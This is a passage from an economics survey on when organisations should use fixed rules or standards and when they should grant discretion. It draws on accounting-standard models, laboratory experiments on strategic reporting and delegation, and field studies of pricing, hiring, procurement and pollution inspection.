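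In return, either team can now build for either department, so fewer sites have to wait. In a formula that Sobel adapts from Crémer and colleagues, profit is the number of sites served times (1 − c × loss), where c is the cost per unit of loss. If c is 10, the common categories are worthwhile only if the firm serves at least 20 per cent more sites. If c is 2, about 3 per cent more is enough. If both departments had the same mix of sites, their own categories would coincide and a common set would add nothing to the loss.

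Local categories are dangerous when people do not notice that their definitions differ. A site that the first department calls "large" should get about 37,500 units, but the second department's team would build 87,500. Crémer and colleagues describe how, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but the Army pilots did not, so the Army pilots did not think they were breaching an order about aircraft in the no-fly zone. The two services also gave opposite meanings to the abbreviation for their area of responsibility. The investigators blamed serious organisational failings rather than any individual, so vocabulary was only part of the cause.

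*Codes in Organizations* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2005) shows that sharing some words and keeping others separate wastes the reader's memory. Suppose nobody can learn more than five words, and an engineer works with two salesmen who meet the same six problems. One salesman uses three words that cover two problems each, and the other uses two words that cover three each. The engineer has to learn all five, yet every word leaves him at least two problems to search through. If both salesmen used the same five words, four could name a single problem each and the fifth could cover the other two. The result depends on everyone having the same limit. A superior who could learn more words might reasonably keep a few special ones for each subordinate.

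A firm can also let departments keep separate vocabularies and employ a manager to translate between them. Crémer and colleagues predict that common categories will replace such managers as communication becomes cheaper. They cite Robert Herbold, Microsoft's chief operating officer from 1994 to 2001, who recalled that common finance and personnel categories brought benefits usually associated with decentralisation. Uniform reporting can thus give departments more freedom to deal directly with one another.

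Departments may not adopt enough common vocabulary on their own, since each must make the effort to learn it while others share the benefit. *Codes in Organizations* also identifies an advantage for early adopters, who can shape the vocabulary to suit their needs. Headquarters therefore has a reason to impose common categories even when managers are honest.

### One benchmark or several

Company accounts involve the same trade-off, but also a conflict of interest, because firms want their reports to look good. A *rules-based* accounting standard sets specific requirements, or "bright lines", that apply whatever the circumstances. A *principles-based* standard states a general aim and requires the firm to judge what it means in each case. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) compares the two in a model where an entrepreneur sells a project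 that needs an investment of 1.

Let θ now be the probability that the project succeeds. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds and a safe one pays 1.5, so the risky one is worth funding if θ is above 1/2 and the safe one if θ is above 2/3. The entrepreneur knows the project's type and θ, while investors see only whether her report is favourable. The principle "report favourably if you expect a profit" implies a different benchmark for each type, while a rule sets one benchmark for both.

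If the two types are equally common, the best single benchmark is about 0.58. With this benchmark, some safe projects that lose money on average go ahead, and some risky projects that would make money on average do not. Schantl and Wagenhofer's formulas give an expected surplus of 0.192 per project, compared with 0.199 if each type had its own benchmark. Using a single benchmark therefore lowers the surplus by about 3 per cent, and the loss would be larger if the projects were less alike.

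The principle is harder to enforce. The entrepreneur always gains from a favourable report, because otherwise investors will not buy the project. A regulator investigates a share λ of favourable reports and fines her k for each unit by which θ falls short of the benchmark s. If investors pay V for a project with a favourable report, she misreports whenever V is greater than λk(s − θ). The benchmark she actually applies is therefore

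s − V/(λk).

The regulator allows for this by setting the official benchmark higher than the one it wants firms to apply. If it investigates 30 per cent of favourable reports and k is 10, it has to require a success probability of 0.70 to get firms to apply 0.58.

The regulator has to establish θ to enforce either standard, but under the principle it also has to find out the type of project, so it can investigate fewer firms with the same budget. Suppose it can investigate 30 per cent of favourable reports under the rule and 20 per cent under the principle. When k is below 3, the regulator cannot enforce separate benchmarks. It has to set both at 1, which no project meets, and even then the entrepreneur overstates too often. The principle then amounts to a rule with fewer inspections. When k is between 3 and about 3.5, separate benchmarks are enforceable, but the rule's extra inspections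 are worth more than the separate benchmarks. The principle is better when k is above 3.5, and when k exceeds about 5.7 investors fund exactly the profitable projects. At k = 3.5, overstating the chance of success by ten percentage points leads to a fine of 0.35, about a third of the investment.

Schantl and Wagenhofer find that intermediate fines work best under a principle if inspectors sometimes mistake a risky project for a safe one. An entrepreneur who met the lower benchmark for risky projects may then be fined for missing the higher one for safe projects, so very heavy fines make her too cautious. If inspectors can tell only broad groups of projects apart, the regulator has to set one benchmark for each group, which is a mixture of a rule and a principle.

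The best standard therefore depends on who enforces it. Schantl and Wagenhofer conclude that a single set of international standards is unlikely to suit countries with very different enforcement. The European Union tried to harmonise enforcement when it adopted international accounting standards, but it did not harmonise penalties.

In the model, the entrepreneur can misstate a project but cannot redesign it to satisfy the rule. Leaving out redesign favours bright-line rules, because a fine for missing a benchmark does not deter a firm that technically meets it. The energy company Enron, for example, structured transactions through special-purpose entities to keep liabilities out of its accounts, and specific US rules made this easier.

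Bright lines can also hide useful differences. US rules generally forbid firms to record intangible assets they have developed themselves, so a promising research programme and a hopeless one may look the same on the balance sheet. Even so, principles tend to accumulate bright lines, because industries lobby for exceptions and auditors, who may face lawsuits over their judgements, ask for clearer guidance.

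In a model by Gao and colleagues, which Schantl and Wagenhofer summarise, firms can manipulate the measurable evidence that a rule relies on, and managers can distort the judgement that a principle relies on. The best standard uses a rule to block a favourable report when the measurable evidence is bad, and allows judgement when it is good. With better enforcement, the best standard relies more on judgement.

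### Policing a principle without fines

Firms are hard to fine when there are no rules to break, so Bijkerk, Karamychev and Swank (2013), in *Aggressive Reporting and Probabilistic Auditing in a Principles-Based Environment*, ask what auditors can achieve without fines. In their model, the firm wants the public to overestimate its value by b, and the auditor wants the public to estimate it correctly. An investigation reveals the true value but is costly for both. Losses are proportional to the error rather than to its square.

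At b = 0.3, an unaudited report from the firm would convey no information. If an investigation costs the auditor 0.1 and the firm 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which the firm truthfully reports whether its value is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, or above 0.6. The auditor never investigates the lowest claim, but investigates the middle one 37.5 per cent of the time and the highest one 69 per cent of the time. The firm is deterred from claiming the next range up because higher claims are more likely to be investigated. The auditor is willing to investigate at random because not investigating either of the two higher claims causes an average error of 0.1, equal to the auditor's cost of investigating.

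The public's average error falls from 0.25 with no information to about 0.05. But investigations cost the firm and the auditor about 0.30 on average, and the firm bears most of this. Investigations are worthwhile overall only if the public values accuracy about one and a half times as much as the auditor does.

The system also fails if an investigation costs the firm too little. The public undervalues a firm near the top of its range, so this firm would welcome an investigation that revealed its true value. Bijkerk and colleagues show that such firms will provoke an investigation by refusing to file a proper report, unless it costs them more than twice what it costs the auditor. This cost works like a fine, but it falls mainly on firms with high values, including honest ones, instead of on those that exaggerate most. Bijkerk and colleagues consider this unjust and suggest that rules with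 fines may work better, although they do not model that alternative. Their result is consistent with Schantl and Wagenhofer's, since in both models a principle works only if firms have enough to fear from an inspection.

### Readers who need to act together

Readers of a firm's accounts often care about what other readers will do. A bank, for example, is more willing to lend to a firm if the firm's suppliers and customers are staying with it. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *The Social Value of Accounting Standards*, show that firms may then benefit from giving up their freedom to choose how they report, even if the firms want only what is best for their readers.

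In the model, readers want to act on the truth about the firm and also to act alike. Each has some private information and may also see the firm's report. Only the firm knows how reliable its report is. Readers rely on the report too little, because each ignores the benefit to others when everyone follows the same source. A firm with a less reliable report would therefore like readers to think the report is more reliable than it is.

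A firm can signal that its report is reliable by letting fewer readers see or understand it, perhaps by using technical language or a narrow channel. Restricting access works as a signal because it does less damage when the report is reliable. The readers who miss a reliable report are more likely to act like those who see it.

A numerical example shows how this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that reliable reports are three times as precise as a reader's own information and less reliable ones twice as precise, that both kinds are equally common, and that readers give 40 per cent weight to matching others. Losses are scaled so that the loss without any report is 1. If a standard requires every firm to report to everyone in the same way, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a loss of 0.082 for readers of a reliable firm and 0.104 for readers of a less reliable one.

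The reliable firm could reduce its readers' loss to 0.080 by withholding its report from about half a per cent of them, and the other firm would not find this worth copying. But once readers expect reliable firms to do this, they assume that a firm reporting to everyone is less reliable. That firm then has more to gain from imitation, so the reliable firm has to withhold its report from about 1.3 per cent of readers to prevent it. The losses are then 0.088 for the reliable firm's readers and 0.112 for the other's, both higher than under the standard. A firm that does not yet know how reliable its reports will be would therefore agree to a uniform standard, but someone has to enforce it once firms learn how reliable they are.

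The argument for uniformity depends on how much readers need to coordinate. With the same precisions, if readers give matching others a weight below about 15 per cent, a less reliable firm no longer wants them to overestimate its report's reliability. Both kinds of firm can then state how reliable their reports are, and discretion is better because readers know how much weight to give each report. Chen and colleagues also assume that a standard report reaches everyone. A standard that only specialists can understand would lose much of its advantage.

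### A few grades or the exact figure

A uniform standard can ask for exact figures or for a simple rating. In ordinary talk, reports are coarse because readers would not believe finer ones. *Disclosure Standards for Corporate Social Responsibility* (Jiang and Xiong, 2025) shows that a policymaker may prefer coarse ratings even when an exact figure would be credible.

They consider spending on social responsibility, such as cleaner production, which investors value but cannot observe directly. Suppose that a firm gains 0.5 for each unit that investors believe it spends, and that spending s costs it s²/2. If the firm has to disclose the exact amount, it spends 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.125. If it instead has to disclose only whether its spending reaches 0.8, it will spend either 0.8 or nothing, because investors cannot distinguish between amounts on the same side of the threshold. Spending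 0.8 gives a profit of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.32, or 0.08, and spending nothing gives zero, so the firm spends 0.8.

A pass mark raises spending only among firms whose gain per unit is between half the mark and the mark. Firms with smaller gains spend nothing, and firms with larger gains cut their spending to the mark. Suppose gains per unit are spread evenly between 0.45 and 1. With a pass mark of 1, average spending rises from 0.725 under exact disclosure to 0.909, while average profit falls from 0.275 to 0.227. The pass mark is therefore better only if the policymaker values the extra spending enough to accept lower profits. Jiang and Xiong find that exact disclosure is always better if only profits matter.

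A mixed standard can do better than either. Suppose firms spending less than 0.9 may disclose nothing and those spending more disclose the exact amount. Average spending is again 0.909, but average profit is 0.248, because the keenest firms can show they spend more than the minimum. Jiang and Xiong compare this to the accounting practice of separately disclosing only items that are large enough to matter.

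Investors can work out what each firm spends, so they are not misled in any of these cases. The rating works by changing what firms do, and firms cluster at the pass mark much as earnings reports cluster at a target. That makes it a poor choice for a headquarters that wants to know what its managers would have done without it. The model's policymaker also counts spending instead of results, so a wasteful project that reaches the mark counts as much as a useful one.

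### Moving items between categories

Firms can also relabel a transaction without changing it. Recurring revenues and expenses affect a company's value more than one-off gains and losses do, but US and international standards do not draw a fixed line between the two. When the category is unclear, a firm can therefore call a gain recurring and a loss one-off. This practice, known as *classification shifting*, makes the underlying business look better while leaving total profit unchanged.

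*A Theory of Classification Shifting* explains how investors respond. Suppose the weight each item should have in the firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. An auditor requires the firm to call items with a weight below 0.6 "non-core" and those above 1.4 "core", but the firm may choose how to classify items in between. It calls all losses in between non-core, so non-core losses have an average weight of 0.7. It calls gains non-core only when it has to, so non-core gains have an average weight of 0.3. Investors who understand this deduct 7 million for a non-core loss of 10 million, but add only 3 million for a non-core gain of the same size.

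The firm does not fool investors on average, but they learn less from its labels than they would with a clear line at 1. If the grey area covered the whole scale, they would learn nothing from the label on a single item. When there are several items, a consistency requirement limits this loss. The firm may not call one item core and a more persistent one non-core, so when it labels two items differently, investors still learn something about which is more persistent.

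*A Theory of Principles-Based Classification* (Konvalinka, Penno and Stecher, 2020) shows that requiring a firm to classify items consistently can work better than a bright line. In the model, the firm chooses its own cut-off between recurring and one-off items but has to apply it to all of them. Suppose it has many gains and a single loss. It sets the cut-off just high enough to call the loss one-off, so it must also call every less persistent gain one-off. If there are three such gains, investors know that the loss is the fourth least persistent item. With a fixed line, they would know only which side each item was on.

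When a report reveals the full order in this way, the average squared error in the share price is 8/(n + 1) times the error under the best fixed line, where n is the number of transactions. The two methods are equally accurate with seven transactions, but with 20 the error under the principle is 38 per cent of the error under the rule. This comparison favours the rule, because it assumes that the line is perfectly enforced and that firms do not design transactions around it. However, Konvalinka and colleagues' result guarantees full information about the order only when the firm has at most one gain or at most one loss. With two of each, a firm may be unable to distinguish itself from a less valuable one.

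The principle also depends on an auditor who insists on consistency, and auditors seem unlikely to do much more than that. Konvalinka and colleagues cite a survey in which senior audit partners described the accounting treatment of specific transactions as highly subjective, which makes the partners reluctant to overturn a firm's choice.

Researchers have closely studied the link between companies' income and how they classify items since McVay highlighted it in 2006. One explanation is that managers move expenses out of core earnings to impress investors. But in all of Konvalinka and colleagues' examples and simulations, firms also classify more items as one-off losses as their income falls, even though investors read the reports sceptically and the labels are informative. The pattern alone is therefore not evidence that companies mislead anyone, and it does not show how much of their core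 earnings comes from shifting expenses. There is a similar dispute about the adjusted earnings that companies publish alongside their official figures. Abarbanell and Lehavy showed in 2007 that firms would behave in much the same way whether they wanted to inform investors or mislead them.

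## What happens when people and organisations restrict discretion?

Company accounts do not show what a manager privately knew or how much his preferred decision differed from the investors', so researchers can use them to test the theory only indirectly. In a laboratory, researchers can set both and then observe what people report. They lose most of that control in field studies, but they can study people in real jobs with higher stakes.

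### How honest are informal reports?

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in three main sessions with 92 places, filled mostly by students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a state from the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the agent, who reported a number to the principal. The principal then chose an action from 1 to 9. She earned up to 110 points, and fewer the further her action was from the state. The agent's earnings fell in the same way as her action moved further from the state plus his bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

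Dividing these biases by ten puts them roughly on the scale of the capacity example. Talk should convey nothing once the bias exceeds 2.5, which corresponds to the limit of 1/4 in the simple model.

As the theory predicts, reports became less informative as interests diverged. The correlation between the state and the report fell from 0.92 at the smallest bias to 0.39 at the largest, 4. But the theory predicts a correlation of zero at that bias, well below what was observed. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*, meaning that agents reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows and principals rely on the reports more than they should.

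The extra information did not always help the principals. The table gives their average points. The last two columns apply the payoff formula to arrangements that Cai and Wang did not test, assuming that an agent who is allowed to decide picks the action he likes best.

| Bias b | Ignoring the report | Talk, predicted | Talk, observed | Agent decides | Agent decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
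| 1.2 | 71.6 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 73.4 |

At a bias of 4, principals would have earned about six points more per round by ignoring the agents' messages and always choosing 5. The agents gained from the communication, earning 36.9 points rather than the 29.5 predicted by the theory. Using the observed results for communication also leaves the ranking of the arrangements much the same. Letting the agent decide would have been better than communication at the two smaller biases, and a cap would have been better at all three.

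The reports at a bias of 4 contained useful information, but principals often misread it. When an agent reported 5, the state averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44 per cent of cases. A principal who took the report at face value would have earned about 70 points, while one who responded with 3 would have earned about 80.

Cai and Wang explain this by how many steps ahead people think. Some agents tell the truth, and some principals believe what they are told. An agent who expects to be believed adds his bias of 4 to the state, so he reports 5 when the state is 1. A principal who expects this subtracts 4 from his report. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. The principal's estimate is too low if she subtracts 4 from a truthful report, and too high if she believes an exaggerated one.

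The result differs from Kartik's model of reporting costs, in which everyone exaggerates by a predictable amount and headquarters can correct for it. In the laboratory, exaggeration varied from person to person, so no single deduction could have corrected it. A manager who knows that his colleagues inflate their figures may therefore still not know how much a particular figure is inflated.

Overcommunication seems to persist as people gain experience. One session lasted 31 rounds, and Cai and Wang found no clear trend towards the equilibrium. The results also changed little when agents saw only a noisy signal of the state. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan, in a related game with five states and a simpler one with three.

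Habitual honesty can break down, however. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two agents report to one principal at the same time, and only the agents know their own biases. The agents exaggerated from the start, and increasingly as the experiment went on, until communication unravelled. The principal could not work out the direction or size of each agent's bias, and each agent might want to offset his rival's exaggeration. A firm should therefore be wary of relying on its managers' habitual honesty if they compete for the same budget.

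### Do people delegate when they should?

In theory, a principal whose agent is modestly biased should delegate the decision instead of asking for advice. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, gave principals this choice in two games. In the first, both sides would do worse under delegation than if the principal decided without learning anything from the agent. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told them the truth.

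In the second game, talk should have conveyed nothing and both sides should have gained from delegation. Most principals now delegated, but a noticeable minority still kept the decision and asked for advice. Lai and Lim think these principals expected their agents to be less than fully strategic and to reveal some information, as some agents did.

People may also value authority for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) found in *The Lure of Authority* that individuals often kept authority even when they would have gained materially by giving it up. Those in control also put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in less than was profitable. Such a preference would make organisations more centralised than the theory recommends, whatever the quality of the advice.

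Neither experiment let the principal limit what the agent could choose. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) added this option in an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Only the agent knows which of four situations holds. In three, both sides want the same project (A, B or C, depending on the situation). In the fourth, the principal wants A, which is worth 120 points to her and 10 to the agent, while the agent wants C, which is worth 120 to him and 10 to her. Project B is a compromise worth 80 to each.

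So the principal's problem is how often she and the agent disagree. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof varied this between sessions. The table gives her expected points from three delegation sets if the agent always picks his favourite, and then what principals did when they had to delegate.

| Chance of conflict | Only A | A or B | All three | Share allowing one project | Share allowing two | Share allowing three |
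|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 68 | 73 | 5% | 29% | 66% |
| 40% | 64 | 70 | 60 | 23% | 64% | 14% |
| 60% | 83 | 73 | 43 | 42% | 45% | 13% |

Principals correctly tightened the limits as conflict became more likely. In the first two rows, the most common choice was the best one. In the last row, more than half left the agent too much freedom. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran the sessions with the lowest and highest chances of conflict in separate waves, starting in 2014, but the comparisons within each wave show the same trend.

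When principals could choose between delegating and asking for advice, only about a third delegated: 37 per cent at the lowest chance of conflict, 35 per cent at the middle one and 29 per cent at the highest. These differences are too small to establish a trend. Being able to limit the agent's discretion had a larger effect. In the second wave, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed this option for the last ten rounds, so principals had to give the agent full freedom or none. Delegation then fell from 35 to 15 per cent at the middle chance of conflict, and from 29 to 6 per cent at the highest. A rule that restricts agents can therefore leave them with more authority overall, because without it the principal would not delegate the decision.

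One objection to such limits is that people resent them and retaliate. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld observed these "hidden costs of control" in experiments without private information. In the Amsterdam experiment, when the principal had barred C and C was best for both sides, the agent could retaliate at a loss of only 10 points by choosing A, which gave both sides nothing, instead of B, which gave each 10. At most one agent in ten did so. Few agents were generous either, as only 13 to 24 per cent settled for the compromise when principals allowed all three projects and interests conflicted.

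### Why advice held its own

Given these preferences, the principals' reluctance to delegate was not obviously a mistake. Advice increased their earnings significantly more than delegation did at the middle chance of conflict, and the difference was not significant at the other two. At the highest chance of conflict, neither was as good as always choosing A.

Advice does relatively well here because the agent is biased only some of the time. In the capacity example, the manager always wants a plant that is slightly too large, so there is always reason to doubt what he says. In this game, an agent who recommends A is believable because he never has a reason to recommend A dishonestly. Agents told the truth almost every time when interests were aligned. When interests conflicted, they revealed the conflict or declined to give information in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases.

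A principal can also influence the agent's recommendations by being unpredictable. When the chance of conflict is 40 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which she responds to a recommendation of C by choosing C seven times in eleven and A otherwise. An agent who faces a conflict then expects 80 points from claiming that C is best for both, the same as he would get by steering her to the compromise, B. He is therefore willing to recommend B some of the time, and her expected payoff is 75 points, compared with 70 under the best delegation set. The uncertainty has the same effect as the lost messages in noisy talk, but it comes from the principal's own choices. No delegation set can reproduce it, because an agent who knows the situation and is allowed to decide takes his favourite of the permitted options.

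Principals responded in this mixed way, but they chose C less often than the equilibrium requires. They chose it half the time when the chance of conflict was lowest and 35 per cent of the time at the middle level. As conflict became more likely, agents' reports remained nearly as informative, but principals relied on them much less.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting principals may help to keep reports informative. A strategic agent would have no reason to recommend B, even when B was best for both, if nobody ever acted on that recommendation. If one principal in ten takes recommendations at face value, the agent has a reason to be accurate whenever interests agree. The other principals could then benefit from more informative reports too.

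Principals in this experiment were also more likely to delegate, when they could choose, if they had earned more from delegation than from advice in the earlier rounds. Their answers to questions about power and control did not predict this choice, although that does not refute the idea that people like authority.

### Two advisers and a restrictive rule

Legislatures face a similar choice when they consider a committee's bill. Under an *open rule*, they may amend it as they like, so the committee only gives advice. A *closed rule*, which forbids amendments, gives the committee much of the power to decide.

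Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested these rules with two advisers who have opposing biases. In theory, a second adviser helps a great deal even under the open rule. In an equilibrium described by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, the legislature's loss is 16b³/3, or about 0.005 when b = 0.1. The loss is 0.031 with one adviser's informal talk and 0.0087 under the best cap.

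The participants' advice improved the legislature's decisions, but it was less informative when the advisers' biases were more extreme. The closed rule is supposed to get more information out of a committee because its members have more influence over the result. The open rule lets the legislature keep the outcome closer to its own preferences. When biases were less extreme, the open rule's advantage outweighed the closed rule's.

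The second adviser changes both delegation and talk, so the result does not cleanly compare the two. A legislature that hears two opposed experts can compare their reports, so it has less need to give either of them the decision. A second opinion is much more useful to a principal who knows each adviser's biases. Minozzi and Woon's experiment also had two advisers, but the principal did not know their biases, and their messages became less useful over time.

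### Does the form of a report make people more honest?

The delegation experiments mainly concern who decides. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also varied what agents could say. In some sessions, the agent could only make a factual statement, such as "The state is 3", or say that he was giving no information. In others, he could only recommend a project or make no recommendation. In both cases, he could choose any message on the list, whatever the truth was, with no penalty for lying.

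When the chance of conflict was 40 per cent, agents who faced a conflict were open about it in 15.7 per cent of cases if they had to make factual statements, but in only 2.5 per cent if they made recommendations. Agents who could use either kind of message were open in 4.5 per cent of cases. When the chance of conflict was 60 per cent, the figures were 16.7 per cent for statements and 7.1 per cent for recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance.

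This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a reference point matters. Only a false statement should cause the discomfort that Bertomeu counts as a reporting cost, because a bad recommendation doesn't contradict a particular fact. The effect is in the expected direction but small. More than four-fifths of agents with a conflict of interest misled the principal even when this required an outright lie. The comparison is also flawed because agents limited to recommendations could be open only by declining to make one, whereas agents limited to statements could also disclose the conflict.

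A separate task suggests that people's honesty depends heavily on the situation. Participants who had been agents in the main experiment each learned a number from 1 to 6 and reported it to someone else, earning more for a higher report. Of the 233, 34 per cent planned to report every number truthfully and 39 per cent planned to report 6 every time. Yet far fewer than a third had been open about a conflict in the main experiment, and honesty in one task poorly predicted honesty in the other. A firm that tests its managers' integrity in one setting may therefore learn little about how honestly they will fill in a form.

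### Making false reports impossible

A much stricter rule has a much larger effect. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) studied how such a rule interacts with commitment. Their discussion paper of the same title (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019, revised 2021) describes how 384 students at New York University played the game.

A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The agent sees the ball and sends a report to the principal, who guesses its colour. The principal earns 2 dollars if she guesses correctly, and the agent earns 2 dollars if she guesses red. In half of the treatments, the agent may report either colour or leave the report blank. In the other half, he must report the true colour or leave the report blank.

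In this experiment, the agent makes the commitment instead of the principal. Before seeing the ball, he publishes a plan for what he will report in each case. After seeing it, he may secretly revise the plan, but the computer ignores the revision with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent.

An agent who is fully bound to a reporting plan does best by misleading the principal only some of the time. If false reports are allowed, his best plan is to report "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A report of "red" is then right half the time, which is just enough for the principal to be willing to guess red. She therefore guesses red, as he wants, in two-thirds of cases. Her guesses are correct in two-thirds of cases, the same as if she had ignored him and always guessed blue. If false reports are impossible, he can achieve the same result by leaving the report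 blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

The theory therefore predicts that the rule against false reports makes no difference when the plan is fully binding. The table shows how informative the reports are, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of an ideal principal who draws the right conclusions from them. Predictions are in brackets.

| | Plan binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
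|---|---|---|---|
| False reports impossible | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.85 (0.57) | 0.77 (0.50) |
| False reports allowed | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.50) |

The results in both rows move in the predicted direction. When agents can lie, a more binding plan makes their reports more informative because it stops them from going back on a promise to be honest. It makes reports less informative when agents cannot lie, because it lets them promise to hide good news, which makes a blank report look better.

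With a fully binding plan, agents who could not lie conveyed more than twice as much information as those who could, even though the two groups should have conveyed the same amount. The real principals' guesses show a similar gap, with correlations of 0.68 when agents could not lie and 0.22 when they could. Lizzeri and colleagues see this as a new reason to make misreporting harder.

They trace the gap to agents who behave as if their plan did not bind them. Such an agent reports "red" whatever the ball's colour if he may lie, and reveals every red ball if he may not. His failure to exploit commitment makes his reports less informative when lies are allowed and more informative when they are not. An aversion to lying would not produce both effects, since it would make reports more informative when lies are allowed.

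Agents went back on honest plans when they had the chance. In the sessions where false reports were allowed and the plan bound them 80 per cent of the time, the published plans alone would have given a correlation of 0.43, while the secret revisions had a correlation of 0.02. Where false reports were impossible, the revisions were more informative than the plans (0.99 compared with 0.83). A manager's promise to report honestly is therefore worth little unless something stops him from going back on it once he knows the facts.

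The experiment supports restricting what agents may say, at least where their interests differ so much from the principal's that ordinary communication fails. But the experiment favours the rule in two ways. An accounting standard or a checklist deters false reports, while the experiment's rule makes them impossible. The rule is also perfectly accurate, because the computer enforces it using the ball's actual colour. An enforcer with only a faulty checklist to go by could not be as accurate.

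### Price limits in sales forces

Firms that sell industrial equipment routinely use a delegation set. They let each salesperson discount the list price by up to, say, 10 per cent, and require a manager's approval for anything more. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, surveyed 261 manufacturers about the authority of one salesperson at each.

These salespeople usually earn a commission on revenue, regardless of production costs. A firm could pay them a share of the profit instead, but profit depends on cost figures that only the firm controls. One manager told Lo and colleagues that a salesperson "would never believe he is not cheated on". The firms therefore base pay on revenue, which both sides can check, and use a price limit to control the resulting bias.

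In the model, the right limit depends on what the salesperson knows. Suppose a machine costs 40,000 to make and customers value it at between 40,000 and 100,000, with all values equally likely. A salesperson who knows a customer's valuation charges exactly that amount, which is also what the firm wants. One who does not know it charges 50,000, the price that maximises expected revenue, while the firm would prefer 70,000.

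If the salesperson never learns the customer's valuation, the firm should set a minimum price of 70,000, equivalent to a maximum discount of 30 per cent from a list price of 100,000. If he learns it half the time, the minimum should be 60,000, because a higher one would block too many profitable sales to customers with lower valuations. If he learns it four times in five, the firm should set no minimum, because a limit would raise the price only in the one case in five where he is guessing and could block profitable sales in the other four. A better-informed salesperson should therefore have more discretion, both because his judgement is more valuable and because knowing the valuation removes the conflict over price.

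The survey fits this account. Firms give more pricing authority to salespeople with longer experience or greater ability, and to those on higher commissions, who have more reason to find out what customers will pay. There is weaker evidence that firms also give more authority when customers differ more from one another. They give less when demand fluctuates or technology changes quickly. Lo and colleagues suggest that in these conditions headquarters knows more about the market than the salesperson does.

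The survey describes what firms choose but does not test whether those choices raise profits. Firms usually set commissions for a whole sales force and discount limits for each person, so pay is more likely to influence authority than the reverse. But a firm that trusts its salespeople for some other reason might give them both high commissions and wide limits.

### When overruling a rule helps, and when it hurts

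*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants, but managers could still hire someone with a lower rating. Workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after the firms introduced the test. Managers who overrode the ratings more often than others with similar applicants hired workers who left sooner.

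Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of the exceptions managers made to the test's recommendations reflected bias or mistakes. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something it missed, their exceptions should have improved the results. How long a worker stays is only one thing a firm cares about, but it matters in jobs with high turnover.

Discretion did better among public buyers in Pakistan. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in the province of Punjab. Some officers received more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents government accountants could demand before paying a bill. These officers paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the accountants had tended to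 hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the accountants did not cause such delays.

The experiment moved discretion from the accountants to another group of agents whose interests, in this respect, were closer to the public's, so it does not show only that discretion beats rules. The fixed list of documents is itself a rule, and it restricted the accountants. They had been free to ask for more documents, and some had used that freedom in ways that cost the government money.

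In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the rate of inspections for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Using a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution.

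### Do bias and local knowledge explain the difference?

In the simple model, discretion beats a fixed decision when the agent's bias is small and their knowledge is valuable. The procurement officers probably knew a lot about local suppliers, and the Gujarat regulator had at least some idea of which plants were dirty. Managers hiring for routine service jobs apparently knew little that the test had missed, or used that knowledge poorly.

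This explanation fits all three cases, but partly because it draws on their results. None of the studies measures bias or knowledge separately and then predicts which arrangement will do better. When a manager's exceptions turn out badly, he may have favoured friends or simply overrated his own judgement. Evidence about his past choices might correct a mistaken manager, but one who favours friends needs a limit. The Amsterdam experiment is more informative because it changed the chance of conflict directly. Under its payoffs, full freedom is the best delegation set at a 25 per cent chance of conflict and the worst at 60 per cent.

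Whether discretion does better than a rule also depends on how good the rule is. The hiring study compared managers' judgement with a test that predicted how long people would stay, while the Gujarat study compared the regulator's judgement with a lottery that used no information about the plants. A rule that sent inspectors to plants with bad pollution readings might have done better than both the lottery and the regulator. The regulator did better than random visits, but we can infer little from this about how it would compare with a good formula. Similarly, the hiring managers might have done well against a worse test.

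The price limits suggest that the choice between rules and discretion is often a matter of degree. The firms in Lo and colleagues' survey neither fix every price nor leave them all to the salesperson, and they adjust the limit to the individual. Setting a limit takes less accurate information than setting a fixed rule, because the firm needs to know roughly how far it trusts a salesperson, but not what each customer will pay.

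### Withholding a standard report

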